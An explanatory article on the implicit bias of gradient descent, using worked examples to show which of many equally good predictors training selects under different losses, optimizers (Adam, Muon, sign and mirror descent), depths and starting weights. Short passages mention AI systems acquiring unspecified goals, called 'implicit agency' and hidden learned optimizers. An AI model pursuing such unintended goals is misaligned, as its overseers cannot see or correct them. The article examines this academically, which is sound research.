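# The implicit bias of gradient descent: which of many equally good predictors training selects

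## Why many different predictors reach the same training loss

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, tends to end at some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well. This tendency is called its implicit bias. A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, from a few dozen in a toy network to billions in a large language model. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives the right answers on a collection of examples. Because there are so many weights, a vast range of settings usually fits the examples, and some of those settings give quite different answers on other inputs. Training ends at one of these settings even if nobody adds a rule for choosing between them.

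Inductive bias is everything besides the data that makes one solution more likely than another, including the network's architecture, the starting weights, the training method and any penalty the designer adds. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the training procedure with no penalty added.

### Predictors, training loss and gradient descent

A predictor is a function that takes an input and returns an answer, or a probability for each possible answer. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, where the predictor takes the colour values of a photograph's pixels and returns a class. Each setting of a network's weights gives one predictor. The goal is a low error rate on new photographs, which the standard theory makes precise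 by assuming that old and new examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so a program can't compute this error rate and can only compute how well the predictor does on the examples in hand.

The training loss is the usual score for this: a penalty for each answer, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At the current weights w the program computes the gradient ∇L(w), a list with one slope per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves every weight against its slope,

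w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where η, the step size, is a small positive number, and does the same again from the new weights. On a large data set one exact gradient is expensive, so deep learning mostly uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average and noisy at any single step.

An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits every training example. Predictors with the same training loss are loss-equivalent, however much they differ in other ways. Textbook theory often analyses the rule "take a predictor with the lowest training error" without specifying which one to take when several tie. A real algorithm has to return a particular predictor, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that in deep learning, SGD breaks the tie.

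### What log loss pins down

Are there really ties to break? For the most common loss a theorem seems to rule them out.

Networks that output probabilities, such as language models, usually train on log loss. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The penalty is a convex function of p, meaning that its curve bends upward everywhere and has no separate dips where a search could get stuck.

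Log loss is also strictly proper, meaning that forecasting the true distribution of outcomes gives a lower expected loss than any other forecast. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier wanted a score for weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not game. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the average log loss per toss is 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.765 for an overconfident forecast of 0.9. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) gives the excess over the minimum as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probabilities η to the forecast probabilities q, Σ ηⱼ log(ηⱼ/qⱼ), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

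The same holds for predictors that take an input. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that the expected loss is minimized if and only if the predictor returns, for each input x, the true conditional distribution of the answer given x, so there is only one best predictor.

### Where the uniqueness gives out

The theorem holds only "almost surely", so the predictor can do anything on a set of inputs that has probability zero under the data distribution. For a language model, that set can be very large. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider an artificial language whose only sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules describe it: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data. A model could complete it so that the counts match, or produce anything else, and its expected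 log loss would be the same.

They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on this language. On impossible prompts, it completed the string with matching counts 43.7% of the time. Two further models, trained with an added signal that either encouraged or discouraged such completions, reached the same minimal test loss but produced them at very different rates. The 43.7% figure comes from one toy set-up from 2024 and doesn't support general conclusions, but the argument only requires that the three models exist. Since their loss was equal, the first model's tendency to match counts must have come from inductive bias.

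Trained predictors can differ even on prompts with nonzero probability, which includes almost all prompts in real data, because real training stops near the optimum rather than at it. Reizinger and colleagues study a simplified model of language in which the target distribution can pick up a task from examples in a long enough prompt. They prove that some distributions arbitrarily close to the target in KL divergence lack this ability. Rare prompts contribute so little to the average loss that a model can get them badly wrong while barely raising it.

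A recent safety proposal faces the same difficulty. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require a training objective with a single global minimum, at the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and data set by Bayes' rule. This is stronger than strict properness on a data distribution because it covers every question in a fixed list, including questions absent from the data. But they write that it does not by itself prevent "implicit agency", their term for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. In their account, training still draws from a very large space of possible predictors, so they add a separate argument about how few of the predictors at any given level of loss are dangerous.

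More basically, the theorem concerns expected loss, which is an average over the whole distribution, while training loss is an average over a finite sample. Suppose some input has a 70% chance of the answer "yes" and occurs once in the training set, with the answer "no". The predictor with the lowest training loss assigns probability 1 to "no" for that input, which does not match the true probability. The training loss also does not constrain the predictor on inputs outside the sample. *Non-Uniqueness of Solutions in Neural Variational Methods* (2026) states the general mechanism as a lemma. If a loss depends on finitely many linear measurements of a function, then adding to a solution any multiple of a function whose measurements are all zero leaves the loss unchanged.

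In a 2017 experiment recounted by Sterkenburg and colleagues, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image data set with random ones, and ordinary networks fitted them almost perfectly. Suppose a network can fit any labelling of 1,000 photographs into ten classes, and it is trained on 500 of them with their true labels. At least 10⁵⁰⁰ predictors reach the same training loss but label the other 500 photographs differently from one another, and nearly all of them are useless. Networks trained on true labels nevertheless do well on new photographs, so training cannot be selecting among these predictors at random.

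Finally, the theorem does not cover weights. As *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) notes, log loss is convex in the network's prediction but generally not in its weights. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and should return 1 for the input 1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this, but their midpoint, (0, 0), returns 0. If the loss were convex in the weights, the midpoint could not be worse than both ends. *A Convex Approximation Framework for Neural Likelihood-Based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) draws the same distinction for a different loss, where the best function is unique but many settings of the weights may represent it.

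### Same function, same training answers, same behaviour

"Equivalent" has had more than one meaning in the last few paragraphs, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about what training selects.

Different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units of a network (the units between input and output), together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged on every input. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a plain layered network has at least as many such relabellings as the product of the factorials of its layer widths. Two hidden layers of ten units each already allow about 13 trillion. Other changes to the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the main ones. For example, the common ReLU unit passes positive signals unchanged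 and blocks negative ones, so doubling the weights going into it and halving those coming out preserves the function. No test of the network's behaviour could detect these differences in weights. Reizinger and colleagues observe that they can still affect further training, because the next gradient step depends on the weights and not only on the function.

Different functions can agree on the training data, as the 10⁵⁰⁰ predictors above and the completions of "abaa" do. Testing on held-out examples from the same source rules out the worst of them but leaves many. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that standard training pipelines in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics could return predictors that performed equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in use.

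Predictors that behave the same on every tested input can also have different internal mechanisms. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence so far is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which units carried the answer, they ran a network on one sequence, overwrote the activity of a few units with their activity on another sequence, and checked whether the output switched to the correct answer for the other sequence. The smallest set of units that switched the output more than 90% of the time had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

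Ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, differed only in their random seed, but they produced different internal mechanisms for completing a sentence with the right one of two names. In two runs, a single attention head (a component that moves information between words) was enough to carry the answer, while in another the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. The runs did not behave identically, since their accuracy ranged from 91 to 99%. He and colleagues constructed two networks whose outputs have identical probabilities at the moment of reading, one with feedback loops and the other a chain without any. No number of input–output trials at that moment can tell them apart, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

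Earlier work found several distinct circuits in networks that do clock arithmetic. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these circuits carry out one algorithm at a higher level of description. Similarly, two heads in one network and three in another may well be the same method with the work divided differently. The measurements therefore prove that behaviour does not determine the circuit, but not that it leaves anything as large as a goal undetermined.

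Differences in mechanism are the ones that matter for goals. In a town where every road has the same speed limit, a program that searches for the shortest route, one that searches for the fastest route, and one that has memorized the answers will agree on every trip. The first two have different objectives, and the third has none. All three may give different answers when a trip includes a motorway, so a difference in mechanism is often also a difference in function on inputs that haven't been tested. But the answers for the town don't reveal which program produced them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which set the terms for much of the later debate about hidden goals, defines an optimizer by its mechanism. A system qualifies only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it, so behaviour that happens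 to maximize something is not enough.

### One training example and two weights

The smallest case with a tie in it needs no hidden units at all. Let the inputs be pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. There is one training input, (2, 1), with target 1. For numerical targets the usual loss is squared error, here ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and it is zero exactly when

2w₁ + w₂ = 1.

That equation describes a straight line in the plane of possible weights, and every point on the line is an interpolating solution. For a new input, (0, 1), the predictor outputs w₂.

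| w₁ | w₂ | Answer on (2, 1) | Answer on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The predictor can give any answer t on the new input and still fit the training example if w₂ = t and w₁ = (1 − t)/2. Many settings tie because one equation cannot determine two unknowns, and this happens even though the loss is convex in the weights. A second training example, say (0, 1) with target 0, would leave only the setting (½, 0), but a network with many more weights than examples generally still has too few equations to determine its weights.

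*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) uses this problem with the two coordinates exchanged to show that two measures of the weights' length single out different points on the same line. Once the training error is zero, the objective is the same for every solution, so the choice among them depends on the algorithm, the starting weights, the way the weights enter the formula, and the path training takes. The solutions in this example are equivalent only in that they agree on the training data. Different weights always give different functions, so two solutions can't be the same function with its weights relabeled or computed by a different internal mechanism. The example is simple enough that we can work out exactly which solution training selects.

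The gradient is zero everywhere on the line, so gradient descent stops moving once it reaches any point there. If it starts at (0, 0), where the loss is ½, and uses a small step size, it approaches one particular point on the line. The loss is zero at every point on the line, so the value of the loss doesn't determine which one gradient descent approaches.

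## Linear models: training selects the smallest-norm or widest-margin solution

The direction of the gradient does determine it. For the training input (2, 1) with target 1, the gradient is

∇L(w) = (2w₁ + w₂ − 1) · (2, 1).

The first factor, the current error, sets the length of the step. Each step runs along (2, 1), forwards or backwards, so weights that start at (0, 0) stay multiples of (2, 1). With a step size of 0.1 they go to (0.2, 0.1), then (0.3, 0.15), then (0.35, 0.175), and the error halves each time. The multiples of (2, 1) cross the line of solutions only at (0.4, 0.2), so gradient descent converges to that point. The trained predictor then outputs 0.2 on the new input (0, 1).

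The point (0.4, 0.2) is also the solution closest to the origin. Its length is about 0.447, compared with 0.5 for (½, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). This tendency to select short weight vectors is an implicit bias.

### Why gradient descent finds the shortest solution

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the argument for any number of examples. A linear predictor with d weights is trained on N inputs x₁, …, x_N, where N is smaller than d and at least one setting of the weights fits every example. The gradient is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the current error, so every step adds a linear combination of the inputs to the weights. However long training runs, the total displacement from the starting point w₀ lies in the span of the inputs, the set of all such combinations.

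Suppose training converges to an interpolating solution w*, and let u be any other. Both give the same answer on every training input, so u − w* is at right angles to each input and hence to everything in the span, including w* − w₀. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖u − w₀‖² = ‖w* − w₀‖² + ‖u − w*‖².

The last term is positive, so w* is closer to the starting point than u is. If training starts at zero, w* is therefore the minimum-norm solution.

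The proof holds for any step size at which training converges. It also covers SGD, because a gradient from a random batch is still a combination of inputs. If training starts at zero, the proof also covers the usual forms of momentum, which add part of the previous step to the current one. Squared error can be replaced by any loss that has a single finite best prediction for each example. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) traces the result for squared error to 1996 work by Engl and colleagues.

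The solution depends on the starting point. From (1, 1), gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.6) and predicts 0.6 for the input (0, 1) instead of 0.2. Training moves the weights only along combinations of the training inputs, so the weights keep their initial component along any direction perpendicular to all of those inputs, such as (1, −2) here.

This is about the strongest case for selection by the optimizer. The proof doesn't depend on how many interpolating solutions lie in any region, and anyone with the data and the starting weights can work out the result by hand.

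### Log loss and the widest margin

Classifiers are mostly trained on log loss. With two classes, each label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of the score w·x decides the predicted class. Log loss on one example is then the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)) with u = y w·x, which is positive for every finite u and falls towards zero as u grows. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, doubling those weights lowers the loss further. Training therefore makes the weights grow without limit instead of converging. But the predicted class depends only on the direction of w, so we can still ask which direction training selects.

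Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to the one with the widest margin. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector with y w·x ≥ 1 on every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and grows no faster than log log t in the exceptions. The nearest example has a score of exactly 1 under ŵ, which makes the margin 1/‖ŵ‖, so the shortest vector gives the widest margin. An older method, the support vector machine, computes the same classifier on purpose.

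The theorem holds for any starting weights, provided the data are separable and the loss is smooth and decreasing, with a slope that decays like e^(−u), as that of logistic loss does. The step size must be below 2/(βσ²), where β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss on one example can change, and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. For logistic loss β is ¼, and for the single input (2, 1) σ² is 5, so any step size below 1.6 works.

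An example with two inputs, (2, 1) and (4, 1), both labeled +1, shows why the margin comes out widest. ŵ is again (0.4, 0.2), which gives a score of 1 on the first input and 1.8 on the second. When scores are large, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−score). At w = 10ŵ the scores are 10 and 18, so the example nearer the boundary counts e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much as the farther one. At 20ŵ the ratio is about 9 million. In the long run, only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, contribute noticeably. Because the weights accumulate gradient steps, their direction approaches a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients, which is the optimality condition for the widest margin.

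The growth is logarithmic because the gradient shrinks. If s is the score of the nearest examples, then up to constants s rises at the rate e^(−s), so e^s ≈ t and s ≈ log t. The loss is about e^(−s), or 1/t. The remainder stays bounded while the weights grow like log t, so the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t.

That is extremely slow. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8 and that of a trillion is 27.6, so going from a million steps to a trillion only halves the error in direction, though it cuts the loss by a factor of a million. Cutting the error to a tenth of its value at a million steps would take 10⁶⁰ steps. Soudry and colleagues also construct a data set on which convergence really is this slow, so no proof could establish a faster rate for all data sets.

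With a rate like this, "any starting weights" can mislead. Train on the input (2, 1) alone with the simpler loss e^(−u), in very small steps, starting from (2, −4). The start is at right angles to the input, so this part of the weights never changes. The score on (0, 1) is

−4 + log(1 + 5T)/5,

where T is the step size times the number of steps. In the limit the predictor puts (0, 1) in the positive class. The score turns positive only when T passes 97 million, by which time the training loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At any earlier stopping time the starting weights decide the answer.

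### Training past zero error

Soudry and colleagues used the theorem to explain why, in practice, loss on held-out examples can rise while the error rate on the same examples falls. If the limiting boundary misclassifies even one held-out example, the growing weights make the predictor increasingly confident in that mistake, and the held-out loss grows like log t.

They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000 through the data, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. This is an old experiment on a network that the theorem doesn't cover, and it gives only weak support to the idea that a widening margin keeps improving predictions. Most of the improvement came before the network had fitted all the training labels. Training error was zero at both pass 2,000 and pass 4,000, and the held-out error fell only from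 8.92% to 8.9% between them.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that gradient descent approaches the widest margin for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of u, but not for losses with polynomial tails. They also showed that dividing each step by the size of the vanishing gradient speeds up the slow convergence under exponential loss, so that the margin converges at the rate log t/√t. Ignoring constants, the gap to the widest margin after a million steps is then 0.014, against 0.072 with a fixed step size.

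Separability is the condition most likely to fail in language modelling, because the same words can have different continuations. Log loss is strictly proper, so it is then minimized by predicting the true frequencies rather than by giving one continuation probability 1, and the weights need not grow forever.

### Changing how the optimizer measures a step

Everything so far is about gradient descent, which measures distance in the ordinary Euclidean way. Mirror descent is a generalization that subtracts the gradient from a transformed copy of the weights:

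∇ψ(w_new) = ∇ψ(w) − η ∇L(w).

The potential ψ is strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above some positive value. With ψ(w) = ½‖w‖², the transformation leaves the weights unchanged and the method is gradient descent. Another choice, for positive weights, is the entropy potential Σ(wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ). Its transformation replaces each weight with its logarithm, so training updates weights by multiplying them, whereas gradient descent adds to them.

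The span argument survives with one change, since it is now the transformed weights that move only along combinations of the inputs. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if mirror descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the solution with the smallest Bregman divergence from the start,

D_ψ(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ⟨∇ψ(w₀), w − w₀⟩,

a measure of separation built from ψ. If training starts where ψ is lowest, this is the solution with the lowest ψ. According to *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025), the result holds approximately for some nonlinear models too.

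In the running example, mirror descent with the entropy potential starts at (1, 1), where the potential is lowest. The logarithms of the two weights then move along (2, 1), so the weights always have the form (z², z). Fitting the training example requires 2z² + z = 1, which gives z = ½. Mirror descent therefore ends at (¼, ½) and predicts ½ on the new input, while gradient descent from the same start predicts 0.6.

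Steepest descent generalizes gradient descent in another way, by taking the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, with length measured in a chosen norm. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. If length is the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, and the method is coordinate descent. If length is the largest absolute change (the max-norm), every weight can move by that amount without making the step longer, so each moves equally far against the sign of its slope. This is the direction used in sign descent.

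In the running example, sign descent from zero increases both weights equally until they reach the line of solutions at (⅓, ⅓). *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves more generally that, in regression on one example, sign descent from zero reaches a solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, provided the steps shrink to zero but their sum is infinite.

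| Method | Start | Solution reached | Smallest among solutions | Answer on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0) | (½, 0) | Sum of absolute weights | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | Euclidean length | 0.2 |
| Sign descent | (0, 0) | (⅓, ⅓) | Largest absolute weight | ⅓ |
| Mirror descent, entropy potential | (1, 1) | (¼, ½) | Entropy potential | ½ |

With squared error, steepest descent doesn't always find the smallest solution in its own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample with three weights and two training examples, the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) with targets 1 and 10, using the norm (Σ|wᵢ|^(4/3))^(3/4). The solution that steepest descent reaches depends on the step size, and even in the limit of tiny steps it isn't the smallest in that norm. The pattern in the table holds partly because there is only one training example.

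In classification, by contrast, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that with the exponential loss e^(−u) on separable data, steepest descent in any norm approaches the widest margin measured in that norm, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size. But the solution found by AdaGrad, an early method that adapts the step size of each weight separately, still depends on its starting conditions in this setting.

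### Adam and Muon

Large models are usually trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's slope and a running average v of the slope squared. It moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/(√v + ε), where the constant ε prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻⁸ in the software library PyTorch. When slopes change slowly and ε is negligible, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

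Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that sign descent, and Adam with ε set to zero, approach the widest margin in the max-norm for any number of classes. Earlier work had proved that Adam with a positive ε approaches the widest Euclidean margin, like gradient descent. The two results are compatible because the gradient shrinks as training succeeds. Once it is much smaller than ε, the denominator in Adam's update is nearly constant, so Adam's step becomes an ordinary gradient step.

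In practice, how long the change takes matters more than where it ends. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated two times for small ε and a step size that falls like 1/√t. The steps become gradient-like after a time proportional to log(1/ε)², but the classifier gets close to the Euclidean margin only after a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. By the first time, the weight vector is already long, and later steps are too small to turn it quickly. In their experiments on eight synthetic data sets, with ε at 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap between the max-norm solution and the Euclidean one remained after the steps had become strongly gradient-like. So for a run of ordinary length on data like these, the max-norm result predicts the classifier better, even though it is false in the limit.

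Muon is a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Qu and colleagues list the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 among those trained with it. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors, called singular values, along different directions. Idealized Muon keeps the directions of the gradient matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved that this kind of descent approaches the widest margin in the spectral norm.

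With a single output, as in the running example, the gradient matrix has only one nonzero stretch factor, so idealized Muon moves in the same direction as gradient descent and reaches (0.4, 0.2). The two methods can differ only when there is more than one output. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) uses one training example whose score is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂, where W is a two-by-two matrix. The solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the Euclidean length of all the entries, has 0.4 and 0.2 on the diagonal. The solution with the smallest spectral norm has ⅓ and ⅓. These values match the table's solutions for gradient descent and sign descent, respectively.

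Exact Muon takes a lot of computation, so the version used in practice divides the gradient by its length plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the stretch factors towards 1. Wu and colleagues proved that, with a small enough step size, this version selects the solution with the widest Frobenius margin, just as gradient descent does. The reason is similar to the one for Adam. Near zero, each application of the polynomial multiplies a stretch factor by about 3.44, so five multiply it by about 485. Once the gradient is tiny compared with 10⁻⁷, that isn't enough to bring any stretch factor near 1. All of them grow by nearly the same multiple, so the update is a rescaled gradient step. Removing the constant doesn't restore the spectral margin, because five applications can then lead to a direction that maximizes neither margin.

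This too is a result about the limit, and it applies only after the gradient has fallen far below 10⁻⁷. If training stops well before then, the theorem doesn't determine which norm better describes the solution.

Batch size can also affect which solution training selects. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives data sets on which Adam without ε reaches the Euclidean margin when it processes one example at a time, but the max-norm margin when it uses the full data set at each step. Sign descent with momentum reaches the max-norm margin at every batch size. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) analyses how small-batch noise changes the geometry of sign descent and Muon. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends margin results to networks with several layers.

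### Which norm, and in which units

These differences also show up in real language models. Qu and colleagues trained two models of 561 million weights, one with Adam and one with Muon, then trained each further on Wikipedia text, once with each optimizer. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, fell more when the model kept its original optimizer. The model that began with Adam fell to 71.0% of its earlier perplexity with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. The model that began with Muon fell to 71.6% with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the optimizers' different implicit biases. The result fits the theory, but the gaps are small and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

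These results don't establish that one norm is the right one. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) points out that knowing an optimizer's implicit bias isn't enough to determine whether it will predict better on new data. In the running example, 0.2 is a better prediction than ⅓ if the true value at (0, 1) is 0.1, but a worse one if the true value is 0.4.

"Minimum norm" has no definite meaning until both the norm and the coordinates are specified, because changing the units of the inputs can change which predictor has the smallest norm. Suppose the second coordinate is a length, recorded in decimetres instead of metres. The training input becomes (2, 10), and the new input (0, 1) becomes (0, 10). The same predictors are still available, but the prediction on the new input changes from 0.2 to 0.96 for gradient descent from zero, and from 0 to 1 for coordinate descent.

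## Deep networks: what layers and starting weights change

Adding layers is another change of coordinates, and it can change which predictor training selects even when the network can express the same functions. Each coefficient of the predictor is a single weight in the linear model, but a product of weights from several layers in a deeper network. Because gradient descent updates the weights rather than the coefficients directly, the coefficients take a different path in the deeper network and can end at a different solution.

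### Diagonal networks and the size of the starting weights

The simplest deep network with this property keeps the coordinates of the input separate. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, write each coefficient of a linear predictor as

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²,

which is equivalent to a two-layer network whose weight matrices are diagonal. The subtracted term allows negative coefficients. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, so all the coefficients start at zero, however large α is.

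Take the running example again, with the training input (2, 1) and target 1. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, and the same holds for vᵢ with the opposite sign, so one grows exponentially while the other shrinks by the same factor. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the coefficients at any moment are

w₁ = 2α² sinh(2s), w₂ = 2α² sinh(s),

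where sinh(s) = (eˢ − e⁻ˢ)/2 and s is a single number that accumulates the error over training. Training stops when 2w₁ + w₂ = 1.

If α is large, a small s is enough to reach that line. For small s, sinh(s) is close to s, so the coefficients stay nearly proportional to (2, 1) and end near (0.4, 0.2), the minimum-norm solution. If α is tiny, s has to become large, which makes sinh(2s) far larger than sinh(s). As a result, w₁ grows far more than w₂, and training ends near (½, 0), the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values). This solution is also sparse, meaning that it has few nonzero coefficients. Going from large to tiny α lowers the prediction on the new input (0, 1) from about 0.2 to about 0.

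The same calculation works for three layers, with wᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³.

| Starting weight α | Answer on (0, 1), two layers | Answer on (0, 1), three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.198 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.0053 |
| 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0000074 |

For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow on the two-layer version fits the data, it reaches the solution with the smallest value of

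Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For z near zero, q(z) is close to z²/4, so when α is large, Q ranks solutions by their sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as α goes to zero, the ranking approaches that of the ℓ1 norm.

In the linear model, training finds the solution nearest to the starting weights. In this network, it does so in both limits of α but not in between. As α shrinks, the function that measures distance from the starting weights also approaches the ℓ1 norm much faster than Q does.

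How small α has to be depends on the data. In the running example with two layers, an α of about 0.014 brings w₂ down to 0.01. If the training input is (1.1, 1) instead, the two coordinates are almost equally useful, and two layers need an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to do the same. Three layers need only about 0.025. This agrees with Woodworth and colleagues' general result that two layers can require an exponentially small α, while three or more need only a polynomially small one.

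The difference matters for prediction when the true rule is sparse. If only r of d coefficients are nonzero, the minimum-ℓ1 solution needs a number of examples proportional to r log d to generalize well, while the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution needs a number proportional to d. With r = 5 and d = 1,000, these are about 35 and 1,000, ignoring constants. But training from a small start is slow at first, because the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero and is small nearby.

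### Lazy and rich training

The large-α case is an example of the kernel, or lazy, regime. Each weight changes by only a small fraction of its size, so the network's output responds almost linearly to the changes. Training then behaves like training the linear model with the network's initial gradients as the input features. The relative sizes of the starting weights still affect the result in this regime. If the weights for the second coordinate start twice as large as those for the first, the large-α limit minimizes w₁² + w₂²/4 instead of w₁² + w₂², and the solution in the running example moves from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.5). In the small-α limit, called the rich regime, the relative sizes don't affect the result.

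Width also affects which regime a network is in. Woodworth and colleagues analysed a network whose predictor is a product of two matrices with k hidden units between them. In the case they could solve exactly, the regime depends on the size of the initial output multiplied by √k, so a very wide network can be in the kernel regime even if its initial outputs are close to zero. They concluded in 2020, from experiments with deep ReLU networks, that standard starting weights lie right at the edge of the kernel regime. If so, real networks are in the intermediate range, where neither simple norm describes the result.

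The sparse limit also depends on the loss. With squared error, the small-α limit is the minimum-ℓ1 solution at every depth D of two or more. An explicit penalty on the squared length of the weights would instead favour a small sum of |wᵢ|^(2/D), which rewards sparsity more strongly than ℓ1 when D is above 2. So even in this simple family, assuming that gradient descent keeps the weights small leads to the wrong prediction for regression with three layers.

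### Finite steps and random batches

These theorems assume infinitely small steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extended them to ordinary gradient descent with any number of layers.

Their proof uses mirror descent. If a two-layer network has wᵢ = uᵢ² with no subtracted term, gradient flow on u moves w along the same path as mirror descent with the entropy potential in the limit of small steps. Starting from u = (1, 1), w ends at (¼, ½), the last row of the table for linear models. Adding a layer therefore has the same effect here as changing the optimizer. With finite steps, each update is a mirror descent step plus a small correction. Training then ends exactly where gradient flow would have ended from slightly different starting weights, and the difference in starting weights is at most a constant times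 the largest step size.

The corrections change the effective starting values mainly for the coefficients that move most, which slightly alters how much each coefficient counts in the ℓ1 norm but doesn't make the result sparser. In a test with 20 examples and 100 coefficients, three of them nonzero, gradient descent still recovered the sparse rule when the coefficients started at 10⁻⁵. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut also proved that SGD converges and described its limit similarly, although they wrote out that proof only for networks without the subtracted term. Their theory requires step sizes below a bound that depends on the data and the depth, but their experiments also converged with larger steps.

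### The margin theorem for homogeneous networks

For classification there is a theorem about much more realistic networks. A network Φ is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights θ by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c:

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x).

Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks have this property if their units have no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), and L is then the number of layers. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) point out in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that homogeneity rules out skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. Transformers use skip connections, so the theorem doesn't cover current language models.

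As in the linear case, scaling up the weights of a network that classifies every example correctly lowers the loss without changing any decision. We therefore use the normalized margin, which is the smallest score y Φ(θ; x) on any training example, divided by ‖θ‖^L. In a linear model this is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training input, while in a ReLU network dividing it by a suitable constant gives a lower bound on that distance.

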